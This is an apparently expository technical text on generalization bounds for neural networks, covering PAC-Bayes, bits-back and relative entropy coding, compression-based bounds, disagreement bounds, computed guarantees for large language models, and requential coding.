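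The code can also use strings of different lengths. In a prefix-free code, no string is the beginning of another, so the values 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. They can serve as prior probabilities, which makes the KL divergence at most the length of the model's string in bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) uses a prior of this kind to turn the size of a compressed network into a generalization bound.

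Any single setting of real-valued weights has probability zero under a continuous prior, so a posterior concentrated on that setting has infinite KL divergence from the prior. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by spreading the posterior over nearby weights. Approximate description length solves a similar problem, that exact real values can take infinitely many bits to write down, by encoding random approximations of the weights.

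### Credit for randomness

We can turn a compressor into a PAC-Bayes bound if its decoder is fixed before the data. Let the prior give each string s probability 2^(−length of s), and let the posterior be the distribution of strings that the encoder produces for the trained network. In bits, the KL divergence between the decoded functions is at most

expected length − entropy of the random string

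The entropy is roughly the number of bits needed to record the encoder's random choices. The divergence can be even lower if several strings decode to the same function.

The earlier code for a constant c between 0 and 1 sends 25 random bits that are each 1 with probability c. For c = 0.3, each bit has an entropy of 0.88, so the KL divergence is 25 × 0.12, or about 3 bits. The divergence is zero for c = 0.5. For c = 0, the encoder always sends the same string, so the divergence is the full 25 bits.

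For weight matrices, the number of bits saved depends on how the weights are spread. Suppose a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has Frobenius norm 10 and all its entries are ±0.01. The position in each of the 201 sketches is then uniformly random, with an entropy of about 20 bits. Subtracting this entropy for every sketch lowers the total from 10,050 bits to about 6,040.

We do far better by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every weight. For an input of length 1, the output then has the right mean and a variance of 1 in every direction, so the noisy matrix is also a 1-estimator. If the prior adds the same noise to the zero matrix, the KL divergence is half the squared Frobenius norm of the original matrix, whatever the number of weights. Here that is 50 nats, or 72 bits.

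### Bits back

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp explained in 1993 why a noisy weight should cost so little. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The two have agreed on a prior. The sender wants to transmit the correct outputs with the help of a trained network:

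1. For each weight, the sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from the posterior.
2. The sender transmits this value using a code based on the prior, and then transmits the network's errors on the training examples.
3. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs, runs the same training algorithm and obtains the same posterior.
4. Knowing both the posterior and the value that the sender picked, the receiver can work out the random bits from step 1.

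The random bits used to sample a weight from the posterior could have carried another message, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the message length. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Sending the weight to the nearest thousandth takes 12.0 bits on average, of which the receiver recovers 8.7. Sending it to the nearest millionth takes 22.0 bits, of which the receiver recovers 18.7. In both cases the net length is 3.3 bits, which is the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior.

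Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace bits-back coding to a 1990 paper by Wallace. The method does not directly give a smaller file for the network. As Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018) point out in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, the receiver gets the bits back only by reconstructing the training outputs, which someone storing just the network does not want to transmit.

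### Sending a random model in about KL bits

Sender and receiver can achieve nearly the same saving without the training data if they share a source of random numbers. In Havasi and colleagues' simplest scheme, both use the same random generator to draw the same list of e^KL models from the prior P, with KL measured in nats. The sender gives each model h on the list a weight Q(h)/P(h), where Q is the posterior, picks one at random in proportion to these weights, and sends only its position, which takes about KL nats. If the posterior equals the prior, KL is zero, so the list has only one model and the sender doesn't need to send anything.

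Sampling from a finite list gives only approximately the right distribution. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe an exact method with an expected length of at most

KL + log₂(1 + KL) + 5 bits

The noisy matrix above would take about 83 bits. Such methods are called relative entropy coding. They save bits because the receiver needs only some sample from the posterior, not a particular one the sender has already drawn.

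The obstacle is computing time, since a list for 72 bits would contain about 5 × 10²¹ matrices. Splitting the message into smaller blocks makes the search feasible but adds overhead to every block. Qiu and colleagues avoid the search when they need only the code's length, which they use to compute guarantees for large language models.

These 83 bits are not an approximate description length, which requires a fixed decoder. Sharing random numbers does not invalidate a PAC-Bayes bound if they are drawn before the data, because they then count as part of the code. The covering argument, however, needs one list that works for every function in the class, and a random list that probably works for any one function may fail for others. Without shared randomness, the message can be much longer than the KL divergence.

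### When the compressor depends on the inputs

The translation into PAC-Bayes requires a fixed decoder because the decoder determines which function each string represents, and therefore the prior. Sketches of a single matrix have a fixed decoder, but the full definition of approximate description length allows a different decoder for each set of m inputs.

In Daniely and Granot's 2022 method for ReLU networks, a string can refer to the training inputs. For example, part of it can mean "add 1 at the 17th training input", so the same string can describe different functions for different training sets. The resulting prior over functions depends on the data, so step 2 of Maurer's proof fails.

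The prior also depends on the data if the encoder sends the seed as a position in a cover built for the training inputs. If the encoder instead sends a median of sketches, the decoder can stay fixed. The encoder can then choose the seed after seeing the inputs, because the seed is part of the posterior, but we can't reduce the bound by counting that seed as random.

Even then, the seed is guaranteed to be accurate only on the training inputs. On a new input it may be so far off that the Taylor series around it diverges. PAC-Bayes would still bound the true loss of the random copy, but the copy might no longer resemble the network. The covering argument avoids both problems because, after symmetrization, it compares functions only on the training inputs.

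Some PAC-Bayes bounds relax the condition on the prior. In *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021), the prior may depend on a pool of 2m examples, as long as it does not depend on which of them are in the training set. This allows the theory to handle classes of finite VC dimension. The setting also seems to suit approximate description length, since one could build the compressor for all 2m inputs in the pool.

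### The price of using one level of accuracy

A PAC-Bayes bound for the random copy becomes a bound for the original network once we account for the difference in their losses. The following derivation, which is not in Daniely and Granot's papers, shows how much this loosens the bound if we use a single level of accuracy instead of summing over scales.

Suppose the class has one output, an n-bit description and a decoder that works on all inputs. Averaging 1/σ² copies gives a σ-estimator that takes n/σ² bits. If we ignore the small confidence term, the PAC-Bayes bound limits the generalization gap of this random copy to about √(n ln 2/(2σ²m)).

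If the loss is 1-Lipschitz, an error with standard deviation σ changes the expected loss by at most σ. We pay this once on the training data and once on new data:

gap ≤ 2σ + √(n ln 2/(2σ²m))

The best choice is σ = ε/4, and the gap is then at most ε when m is about 22n/ε⁴.

A smooth loss does better. Suppose its second derivative is at most 1 in absolute value, and let e be the error of the copy. The loss then changes by a multiple of e plus at most e²/2. The copy is right on average, so the first part has mean zero and the expected loss changes by at most σ²/2. This gives

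gap ≤ σ² + √(n ln 2/(2σ²m))

With σ² = ε/3, about 2.3n/ε³ examples are enough. *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) uses a similar second-order expansion to get from a noisy classifier to the original one.

Summing over scales reduces the order to n/ε², up to logarithms, but the constants are large. The table applies all the methods to the earlier class of linear functions, with 1,000 variables, weight vectors of length at most M = 10, inputs of length at most 1 and n = 6,030. The target is ε = 0.1. In the rows with Gaussian noise, the KL divergence is M²/(2σ²) nats.

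| Method | Order of examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches, one level, Lipschitz loss | n/ε⁴ | 1.3 billion |
| Sketches, one level, smooth loss | n/ε³ | 14 million |
| Sketches, sum over scales, Lipschitz loss | n/ε² | 6.3 billion |
| Gaussian noise, one level, Lipschitz loss | M²/ε⁴ | 16 million |
| Gaussian noise, one level, smooth loss | M²/ε³ | 170,000 |
| Direct Rademacher calculation, Lipschitz loss | M²/ε² | 40,000 |

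At this accuracy, the sum over scales needs more examples than either single-level bound. It needs fewer than the single-level bound for Lipschitz losses only when ε is below about 0.04. The choice of random copy matters even more, since Gaussian noise reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of more than 80 in both cases.

### Gaussian noise on every weight

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gives the PAC-Bayes result closest to the 2019 description-length bound. The result covers ReLU networks of any depth. The proof adds Gaussian noise to all the weights, but the final bound applies to the network without noise.

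The proof uses margins to get back to the original network. Let γ be a chosen margin, and suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every output score by less than γ/4 on all possible inputs. The difference between two scores then changes by less than γ/2. If the original network makes a mistake, the noisy one must have a margin below γ/2. If the noisy network has such a small margin on a training example, the original has a margin below γ there. The original network's true error is therefore at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, plus

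4√[(KL + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1)]

The proof keeps only the noise that meets the γ/4 condition, which at most doubles the KL divergence and adds 2.

It remains to find out how much noise the network can tolerate. Let the network have t layers of width d, inputs of length at most B, and weight matrices W_i that receive noise U_i. If the spectral norm of each U_i is at most 1/t of that of W_i, the output moves by at most

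e · B · ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_t‖ · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_t‖/‖W_t‖)

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm and e ≈ 2.718. Rescaling a ReLU network's layers against each other leaves its outputs unchanged, so Neyshabur and colleagues can assume that all layers have the same spectral norm β. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2d ln(4td)) in every layer, with probability at least 1/2. The output then stays within γ/4 if

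σ = γ / (42tBβ^(t−1) · √(d ln(4td)))

The noise level must not depend on the trained weights, because the prior uses it too. The proof therefore fixes a grid of values for β in advance and applies the bound to each.

With a prior centred on zero, the KL divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². If the depth, spectral norms and margin are constant, the inputs have length √d, and the Frobenius norms are at most F, the PAC-Bayes bound gives a sample complexity of order d²F²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The 2019 description-length bound is smaller by a factor of d when both bounds measure the weights from zero.

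This factor comes from how the two proofs measure noise. Take a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01. It stretches some unit vector to a length of about 0.63. For a fixed unit vector, however, the error in any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Neyshabur and colleagues use the larger number because their proof needs accurate outputs on all inputs at once, and they assume each layer magnifies the error as much as it can. Approximate description length uses the smaller number. The ratio between them is about 2√d, and its square accounts for the factor of d.

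The noise in the PAC-Bayes proof is so small that any bias in the mean after each activation is harmless. The proof can therefore handle ReLU at any depth without seeds or Taylor series.

The numbers are no more useful than those from approximate description length. For three layers with d = 1,000, spectral norms of 1 and γ = 1, σ is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Even if each layer were only 5 from the prior's centre, the KL divergence would be about 8 × 10¹² bits. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Bartlett and colleagues' later bound, based on the (2,1) norm, is always at least as good as theirs.

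One could centre the prior on the initial weights to take advantage of small changes during training, although rescaling the layers would then change their distances from the centre. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) suggest doing the equivalent for compression by fixing the initial weights in advance and compressing only the difference between them and the trained weights. They also prove Neyshabur and colleagues' bound without Gaussian noise, by removing the small singular values of each weight matrix and counting the parameters of the low-rank matrix that remains.

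PAC-Bayes is usually the better choice for a numerical guarantee, because one can measure the KL divergence for a particular trained model. Approximate description length is more useful for showing how the sample complexity of a class of networks grows with their width and norms.

| | What is random | What is fixed before the data | Which model the bound covers | Can a number be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
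| PAC-Bayes with a spread-out posterior | The model's weights, at every prediction | The prior | The randomized model | Yes, from the KL divergence and the average training loss |
| PAC-Bayes with a point-mass posterior | Nothing | The code | The model that the string describes | Yes, from the length of the string |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Gaussian noise on the weights, in the proof only | A prior centred on zero and a grid of noise levels | The original network, with a margin on the training data | Yes, but it is far too large to be useful |
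| Approximate description length | The encoder's string, in the proof only | The class, with its norm bounds and reference matrices | Every network in the class | In principle, but the constants make it far too large |

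## Making a bound for the compressed network cover the original

Suppose we train a network f, compress it into a copy g that takes few bits to describe, and apply the finite-class bound. The bound limits the error of g on new data, but the user still runs f. Even if f equals g on every training input, f could be wrong on every other input. The bound on g would be unchanged, but f would have a true error of 100%.

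If the original network f and the compressed network g had similar outputs on new data, their losses on that data would be similar too. But whether their outputs are similar on new data is itself a question of generalization, and the difference between f and g can be as complicated as f.

### Random signs and a helper string

Arora and colleagues built their 2018 framework around the margin loss, the fraction of examples with a margin of at most γ. At γ = 0 it is the ordinary error. If every score of g is within γ/2 of the same score of f on the training inputs, then g correctly classifies every training example that f gets right by more than γ. (The paper lets each score move by γ, but two scores moving towards each other could then close a margin of 2γ.) If g has q parameters with r possible values each, the finite-class bound gives, with high probability,

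true error of g ≤ training margin loss of f + O(√(q log r / m))

To compress a weight matrix A, the algorithm draws k matrices M₁, …, M_k whose entries are independent random signs, +1 or −1. It computes the inner product ⟨A, M_j⟩ with each matrix and replaces A with the average of the k matrices ⟨A, M_j⟩ · M_j.

Each of these matrices has mean A. Each entry of ⟨A, M⟩ · M is a sum of the entries of A, each multiplied by a product of two signs from M. The product of signs at two different positions is zero on average, and a sign times itself is always 1, so on average only the matching entry of A remains. For the vector (3, 4), equal signs give (7, 7) and opposite signs give (−1, 1), which average to (3, 4).

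The sign matrices contain far more bits than A itself, but they don't count towards the description because they form a helper string, which is arbitrary but fixed before anyone sees the training data. For each helper string, the k inner products, rounded to a grid, determine the compressed matrix, so only finitely many compressed matrices are possible.

Daniely and Granot's random sketch keeps a single entry of the matrix and needs no helper string. Arora and colleagues tried a similar sparse compression on linear classifiers and found it too unreliable for their purpose. A sparse copy is accurate on any one input with reasonable probability, but it always fails on some inputs. With random projections, the probability of failure falls exponentially with k, so one copy can be accurate on all m training inputs. For inputs and weight vectors of length 1, this improves the error bound from order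 (γ²m)^(−1/3) to order (γ²m)^(−1/2), up to logarithms. With γ = 0.1 and m = 60,000, these expressions equal about 0.12 and 0.04.

### Measuring how a network damps noise

A worst-case analysis multiplies the error from compressing one layer by the spectral norm of every later layer. Arora and colleagues found that the error in trained networks is much smaller than this bound. They added Gaussian noise, with a length 10% of the input's, to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The relative error shrank rapidly as the noise passed through the later layers.

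They measured this stability with four quantities, each taken at its worst value over the training inputs:

- **Layer cushion μ:** the length of a layer's output divided by the product of its Frobenius norm and the length of its input. It is 1/√d for the d-by-d identity matrix, and 1 for a rank-one matrix whose input points in the direction that the matrix stretches.
- **Interlayer cushion:** the same ratio for the linear map that approximates the network between layer i and a later layer. μ_(i→) is the smallest such value for layer i, and is at most 1/√d if the layer has d neurons.
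- **Activation contraction c:** the largest factor by which an activation shortens a vector. It is √2 if ReLU removes half of the squared length.
- **Interlayer smoothness:** a measure of how nearly linear the later layers remain when compression noise enters them. For t layers, the theorem requires a value of at least 3t.

The resulting bound on the true error of g is the training margin loss of f plus, up to logarithms, a constant times

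√[c²t² · max‖f(x)‖² · Σ 1/(μ_i² μ_(i→)²) / (γ²m)]

This contains no product of norms. The smoothness condition also lets the proof work with ReLU, because it directly limits how much the activations affect the compression noise, even if that noise becomes biased.

The constants in the paper's formula are still so large that the compressed network can have more parameters than the original. For a three-layer network with d = 1,000, one output, m = 60,000 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives the compressed network at least 28 million parameters, even if every cushion is as large as possible and c = 1. The original has about 2 million weights.

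Arora and colleagues left out constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth when they evaluated their bound. These are their results for several layers of VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10:

| Layer | Weights | Effective parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
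| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The later layers, which hold most of the weights, compress very well. But the count for layer 6 alone is about 70 times the number of training images, so the bound is uninformative even ignoring its constants. It is still many orders of magnitude below the norm-based bounds used for comparison, the best of which was about 10¹⁵.

The measured quantities track generalization. Arora and colleagues trained AlexNet once on the correct CIFAR-10 labels and once on shuffled labels. Both networks fitted their training data perfectly, but validation accuracy was 77.22% with correct labels and 9.86% with shuffled labels. The network trained on correct labels had larger layer cushions and a smaller activation contraction. For VGG-19, the bound and the test error both kept improving after the training error had almost reached zero.

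All these guarantees are for the compressed network g. Arora and colleagues note that they could extend them to the original network f by showing that the stability properties hold on every possible input, not just the training set, but they left this for future work.

### Compression that works on every input

One way to make the bound cover the original network f is to require more of the compression algorithm. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) lets the algorithm use random numbers drawn independently of the sample. For every network in the class and every possible input, the compressed network's output must be within a small relative error of the original's, except with probability 1/m over the random numbers.

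Their proof uses a normalized margin, the usual margin divided by the length of the score vector, and a compression accurate enough to change this margin by less than γ/2:

1. If f misclassifies a new input, its margin there is zero or negative. The margin of g is then at most γ/2, except with probability 1/m.
2. For nearly every draw of the random numbers, the possible copies form a finite list on which training and true margin losses at γ/2 are close.
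3. If f has a margin above γ on a training example, g has a margin above γ/2 there, again except with probability 1/m.

Averaging over the random numbers connects the true error of f to its own training margin loss:

true error of f ≤ L + O(√(ΔL) + Δ)

Here L is the training margin loss of f, and Δ is log(list length · m/δ)/m. If L is zero, the bound is of order Δ instead of √Δ. The averaging also avoids a difficulty with shared random numbers, since no single list has to work for every network in the class.

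Grønlund and colleagues applied this to support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained for a large margin. They multiply the weight vector and the inputs by the same random matrix, then randomly round the compressed weights. For inputs of length B, the matrix has about (B/γ)² log m rows. This recovers the best known bound, in which Δ is of order ((B/γ)² ln m + ln(1/δ))/m and does not depend on the number of input coordinates.

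In boosting, a classifier is a weighted vote of simple rules. The compression draws rules at random, with the weights as probabilities, and averages them, as in Maurey's method. The resulting bound again matches the best known one, but its constants are large. With 1,000 rules, a margin of 0.5 and m = 60,000, each compressed vote has about 6,000 draws and takes about 60,000 bits, so Δ is already about 1.

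### A gap in the extension to deep networks

Arora and colleagues' compression depends on cushions and other quantities measured on the training set. Grønlund and colleagues therefore require the compression to be accurate only on inputs where these quantities stay within the measured limits. They then state a version of Arora and colleagues' bound for the original network. The proof relies on the claim that if no training input falls outside the limits, few new inputs do.

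This claim holds for a network chosen before the data are drawn, but not in general for a trained network. The general theorem behind the result fails as stated. For a counterexample, suppose the correct label is always +1, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, and the class contains all functions with values ±1. Let the measured quantity be 0 where a function outputs +1 and 1 where it outputs −1. When the limit is below 1, every function can be compressed to the constant +1, which matches the original wherever the quantity is within the limit, as the theorem requires.

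The function that outputs +1 on the m training inputs and −1 everywhere else is a counterexample. Its measured quantity is 0 on the training set and the list contains one function, so the theorem would give a true error of order (log m)/m, but the true error is 1.

The simpler theorem and its results for support vector machines and boosting are unaffected, but the deep-network result needs another condition or more data. It would be enough to measure the stability quantities on fresh inputs, which would not need labels.

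### A restricted class for the original

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, split the generalization gap of the original network f into the gap of the compressed network g plus the difference between the two gaps. The gap of g is small because g belongs to a small class. If f and g typically differ by r, an average of m loss differences of size r is usually within about r/√m of its expected value. The compression error therefore adds about r/√m to the bound, whereas a direct comparison of losses would add r. With r = 0.1 and m = 60,000, r/√m is about 0.0004.

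Since f and g depend on the data, the proof must hold for every pair that training and compression could produce. It uses local Rademacher complexity, which is computed only over differences f − g up to a certain size. The proof must also show that f and g are close on new data. Both steps require f to lie in a restricted class chosen before seeing the data. If that class contains every network of the given size, the bound again depends on the number of weights.

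One workable restriction is that the jth largest singular value of every weight matrix is at most a constant times 1/j^α, with α > 1/2. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its perpendicular main directions. Under this restriction, the main term of the bound grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of weights. For three layers of width 1,000 and 60,000 examples, using the 3,000 neurons gives √(3,000/60,000), or about 0.22, while using the 2 million weights gives about 5.8. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and factors for depth and norms.

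Suzuki and colleagues get a smaller main term if the activations within each layer are also strongly correlated, so that the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix fall like 1/j^β with β > 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, the number of neurons enters this term only as its 2/3 power, so 3,000 neurons count as about 208. The theorem also assumes Lipschitz losses and activations, and bounded inputs and outputs. Its bound contains an unspecified universal constant, so it describes how the generalization gap scales but cannot give a numerical guarantee for a particular network.

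### Counting disagreements on fresh data

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, replace assumptions about f with additional data. They take any second model h that has a good guarantee of its own, called the surrogate, and use the fact that f can be wrong where h is right only if the two disagree:

true error of f ≤ true error of h + probability that f and h disagree

The disagreement probability does not depend on the correct labels, so one can estimate it from unlabeled inputs that neither model used in training. If the models agree on all of 10,800 fresh inputs, then with 99% confidence they disagree on at most 0.04% of new inputs, regardless of f's architecture or how it was trained.

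Bazinet and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. They set aside 10,800 and 9,000 training images to measure disagreement. The table shows upper bounds on the error of the original networks:

| Source of the guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate trained with Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
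| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Norm-based bound, no surrogate | 3 × 10⁸% | 4 × 10²¹% |
| Measured test error of the original | 0.50% | 5.84% |

On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a guarantee of 20.15%, and disagreement added about 15 percentage points. The best results did not involve compression, since the surrogate in the first row gets its guarantee from testing on held-out labels. The researchers first trained the compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate on half of the training set, and the part trained afterwards, whose code takes only about 30 bytes, improved it little, if at all.

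If the fresh data has labels, testing f directly is better. An error rate of 5.84% on 9,000 labeled images would bound f's true error at about 6.4%. The method is therefore most useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

One can also train the surrogate to imitate f on the unlabeled data. The disagreement bound must then hold for every surrogate that training could have produced, so the surrogate's description length appears twice in the bound. Bazinet and colleagues did this for two language models that classify Amazon reviews, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. For DistilBERT, the guarantee was 0.059 and the measured test loss 0.012. For GPT-2, which is about twice as large, the guarantee was 0.152 and the test loss 0.010.

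### One trained network or a whole class

Arora and colleagues' compression and approximate description length both allow a copy to be accurate only on the m training inputs, but only approximate description length gives a bound for the original networks. Its covering argument works because every network in the class has a short description on every possible set of m inputs. Arora and colleagues show only that one trained network is compressible on its own training set, and the same network might not be compressible on another sample.

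In return, Daniely and Granot have to allow for the worst network within their norm bounds. A bound for one trained network can instead use measurements of the errors that reach its output, which are far smaller than worst-case error growth would produce.

A certificate for one network does not show how the gap scales. Disagreement bounds explain even less about why f generalizes, because they use only its predictions. Two networks with the same predictions would get the same certificate, even if one had moved much further from its initial weights.

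## Computing a guarantee for a large trained model

The constants in approximate description length are too large to certify any particular network. In practice, it works better to compress the trained model into an ordinary file, count the file's bits, and put that count into the finite-class bound or its PAC-Bayes version. This cruder method has given informative guarantees for language models with up to 70 billion weights.

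### The procedure

1. Before looking at the data, fix everything the decoder needs, including the architecture, the random initial weights, the file format and the decompression program.
2. Train the model.
3. Compress it, for example by removing weights or rounding them to a few values.
4. Count every bit that the decoder needs to rebuild the compressed model.
5. Measure the compressed model's average loss on the training examples.
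6. Put the size, the loss and the number of examples into the bound.
7. State the result for the compressed model, since the bound does not cover the original.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtained very small files this way. They trained only a short list w of d numbers and computed all the network's weights as θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ holds the random initial weights and P is a fixed random matrix. A seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so only w costs bits. They rounded each entry of w to one of L values, which they also learned, and gave common values shorter codes. If an entry then takes H bits on average, the file needs at most

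⌈dH⌉ + L(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits

The middle term is the number of bits needed to store the L values and how often each occurs. With d = 1,000, L = 7 and H = 2.5, the file takes 2,684 bits.

Their best file for MNIST was 0.38 KB, or about 3,040 bits. Marking where the file ends adds about 23 bits. The total is about 0.035 nats for each of the 60,000 training images. Suppose the compressed network gets 4% of the training images wrong. With 95% confidence, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound then puts its true error below about 11.5%, while the square-root form gives a looser bound of 17%. The published guarantee was 11.6%.

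### Mistakes that invalidate the guarantee

The best values of d and L depend on the data, as does any other setting chosen by trying several options. This is allowed if the file records the choice. Recording one of K settings takes ⌈log₂ K⌉ bits, so a search over 1,000 settings adds only 10 bits. It is a mistake to leave the choice out, or to put something fitted to the trained weights, such as the list of rounded values, in the decoder without counting its bits.

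Another mistake is to combine the original model's accuracy with the compressed model's size. If the original gets 2% of the training examples wrong and the compressed version gets 10% wrong, the calculation has to start from 10%. It can start from 2% only if it also adds the increase caused by compression.

Fine-tuning brings a similar risk. If the decoder already contains a pretrained model, only the changes to that model count toward the description length, but the pretrained model must not have been trained on the examples used to compute the guarantee.

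The bounds also assume independent examples. Copying every training example 100 times would make the square-root bound on the gap ten times smaller without adding any information. Neighbouring words in a document are not independent, so a text of 1,000 words does not automatically count as 1,000 examples.

### Image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues' 2018 paper gave the first informative guarantee for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. They compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to 452 KiB by removing 67% of its weights and rounding the rest. The network tolerated some Gaussian noise on the remaining weights, so the bits-back argument reduced its effective size by 102 KiB, to 350 KiB. The noisy network classified 65% of the training images correctly. The resulting upper bound on its error for new images was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9%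 for random guessing.

That size is still more than two bits per training image. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 KiB. Four years later, Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network to 46.3 KB, but their error bound was still 93.5% or 94.1% (the paper gives both figures). The size and the bound together imply that the compressed network misclassified roughly three quarters of its training images. This loss of accuracy offset much of the gain from the smaller file.

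The table shows upper bounds on the error:

| Dataset | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | Same, with a prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.6% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

For the last column, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the data and then counted only the bits needed to adapt it to the rest. The bounds were best when they barely adapted it. The calculation is then little more than a test on held-out labels, so it gives a good guarantee but cannot explain why the first part of training worked.

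### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so the loss on a single prediction has no upper limit. Researchers bound the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over tokens. If the uniform distribution has weight α and there are V possible tokens, the loss is at most log(V/α).

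*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) avoided the problem of dependent tokens by treating each stretch of 1,024 tokens as one example. Its bound for a heavily compressed GPT-2 was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Without compression, the bound was 65.37. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), the compression was so severe that the models wrote ungrammatical text.

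The 2024 paper found a way to count single tokens. Take the loss on each token and subtract its expected value given the preceding text. The difference has mean zero whatever came before. A running sum of such differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits it in much the same way as Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent terms. The gap is then at most about

Δ · √(file size in nats / (2 · number of tokens))

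where Δ is the range of the smoothed loss.

Lotfi and colleagues applied this to LLaMA2-70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per weight, the file has about 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits for each token in the dataset. If Δ is 18 bits, the gap is at most about 3.6 bits per token. For comparison, random guessing among the model's 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 15 bits per token. They compressed the weights by ordinary rounding after training, and the rounded models still produce good text.

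This result has a narrower meaning than the bounds for images. It bounds the average loss we would get if we kept every context in the dataset and redrew only the next token, so it does not cover new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this loss is still informative, because most contexts have many possible continuations. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this loss had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

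Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss varies from token to token. For N weights at b bits each and D training tokens, let

C = (N/D) · b · ln 2

plus a negligible confidence term. The true loss of the rounded and smoothed model then exceeds the original's training loss by at most

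C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (increase in training loss from rounding)

where Σ measures the variation in the loss. The main term is now proportional to C instead of √C, which helps because C is well below 1.

The best use of a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, with b = 3, V = 50,000, Σ = 0.1 and a rounding cost of 0.1, the bound on the difference is about 1.7 nats per token (Finzi and colleagues round it to 1.8). The training loss is about 2 nats per token, so the guarantee is below 4 nats, compared with 10.8 for random guessing.

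"Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale" tests its bound on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. At 20 training tokens per weight, the larger models had better bounds because their loss varied less from token to token and rounding their weights increased it less. At this fixed ratio, C, the model's description length per training token, stays the same as models grow unless the number of bits per weight falls.

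### Requential coding

Storing a rounded value for every weight takes at least one bit per weight, however little the model has learned. *Requential Coding*, published by Qiu and colleagues in July 2026, encodes the training process instead of the weights.

An older method, prequential coding, also does this. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender compresses each batch of training data using the model's current predictions and transmits it, then both sides train on it. At the end the receiver has the trained model. But the message has to contain the exact training text, including details that no model could predict. For models with 100 million weights, Qiu and colleagues found that this message was longer than a file that stores each weight in 32 bits.

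Requential coding replaces the real text with text that the model generates itself. It uses two models, a teacher and a student, usually with the same architecture and starting weights:

1. The teacher trains on real data. Only the sender has the teacher.
2. The student generates a list of candidate batches of text. The sender and receiver can both produce this list, because they have the same student and the same random numbers, from a seed fixed before the data.
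3. The sender picks a candidate in such a way that the chosen batch has the same distribution as text written by the teacher, and sends its position in the list. By relative entropy coding, this takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's.
4. Both sides train their copy of the student on the chosen batch and return to step 2.

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible next words, while the student assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. Sending one particular word would take about 1.03 bits on average. The KL divergence is only 0.03 bits, because the receiver can use any word drawn with the teacher's probabilities. The total code length is roughly the sum of the KL divergences over all batches and does not depend directly on the number of weights.

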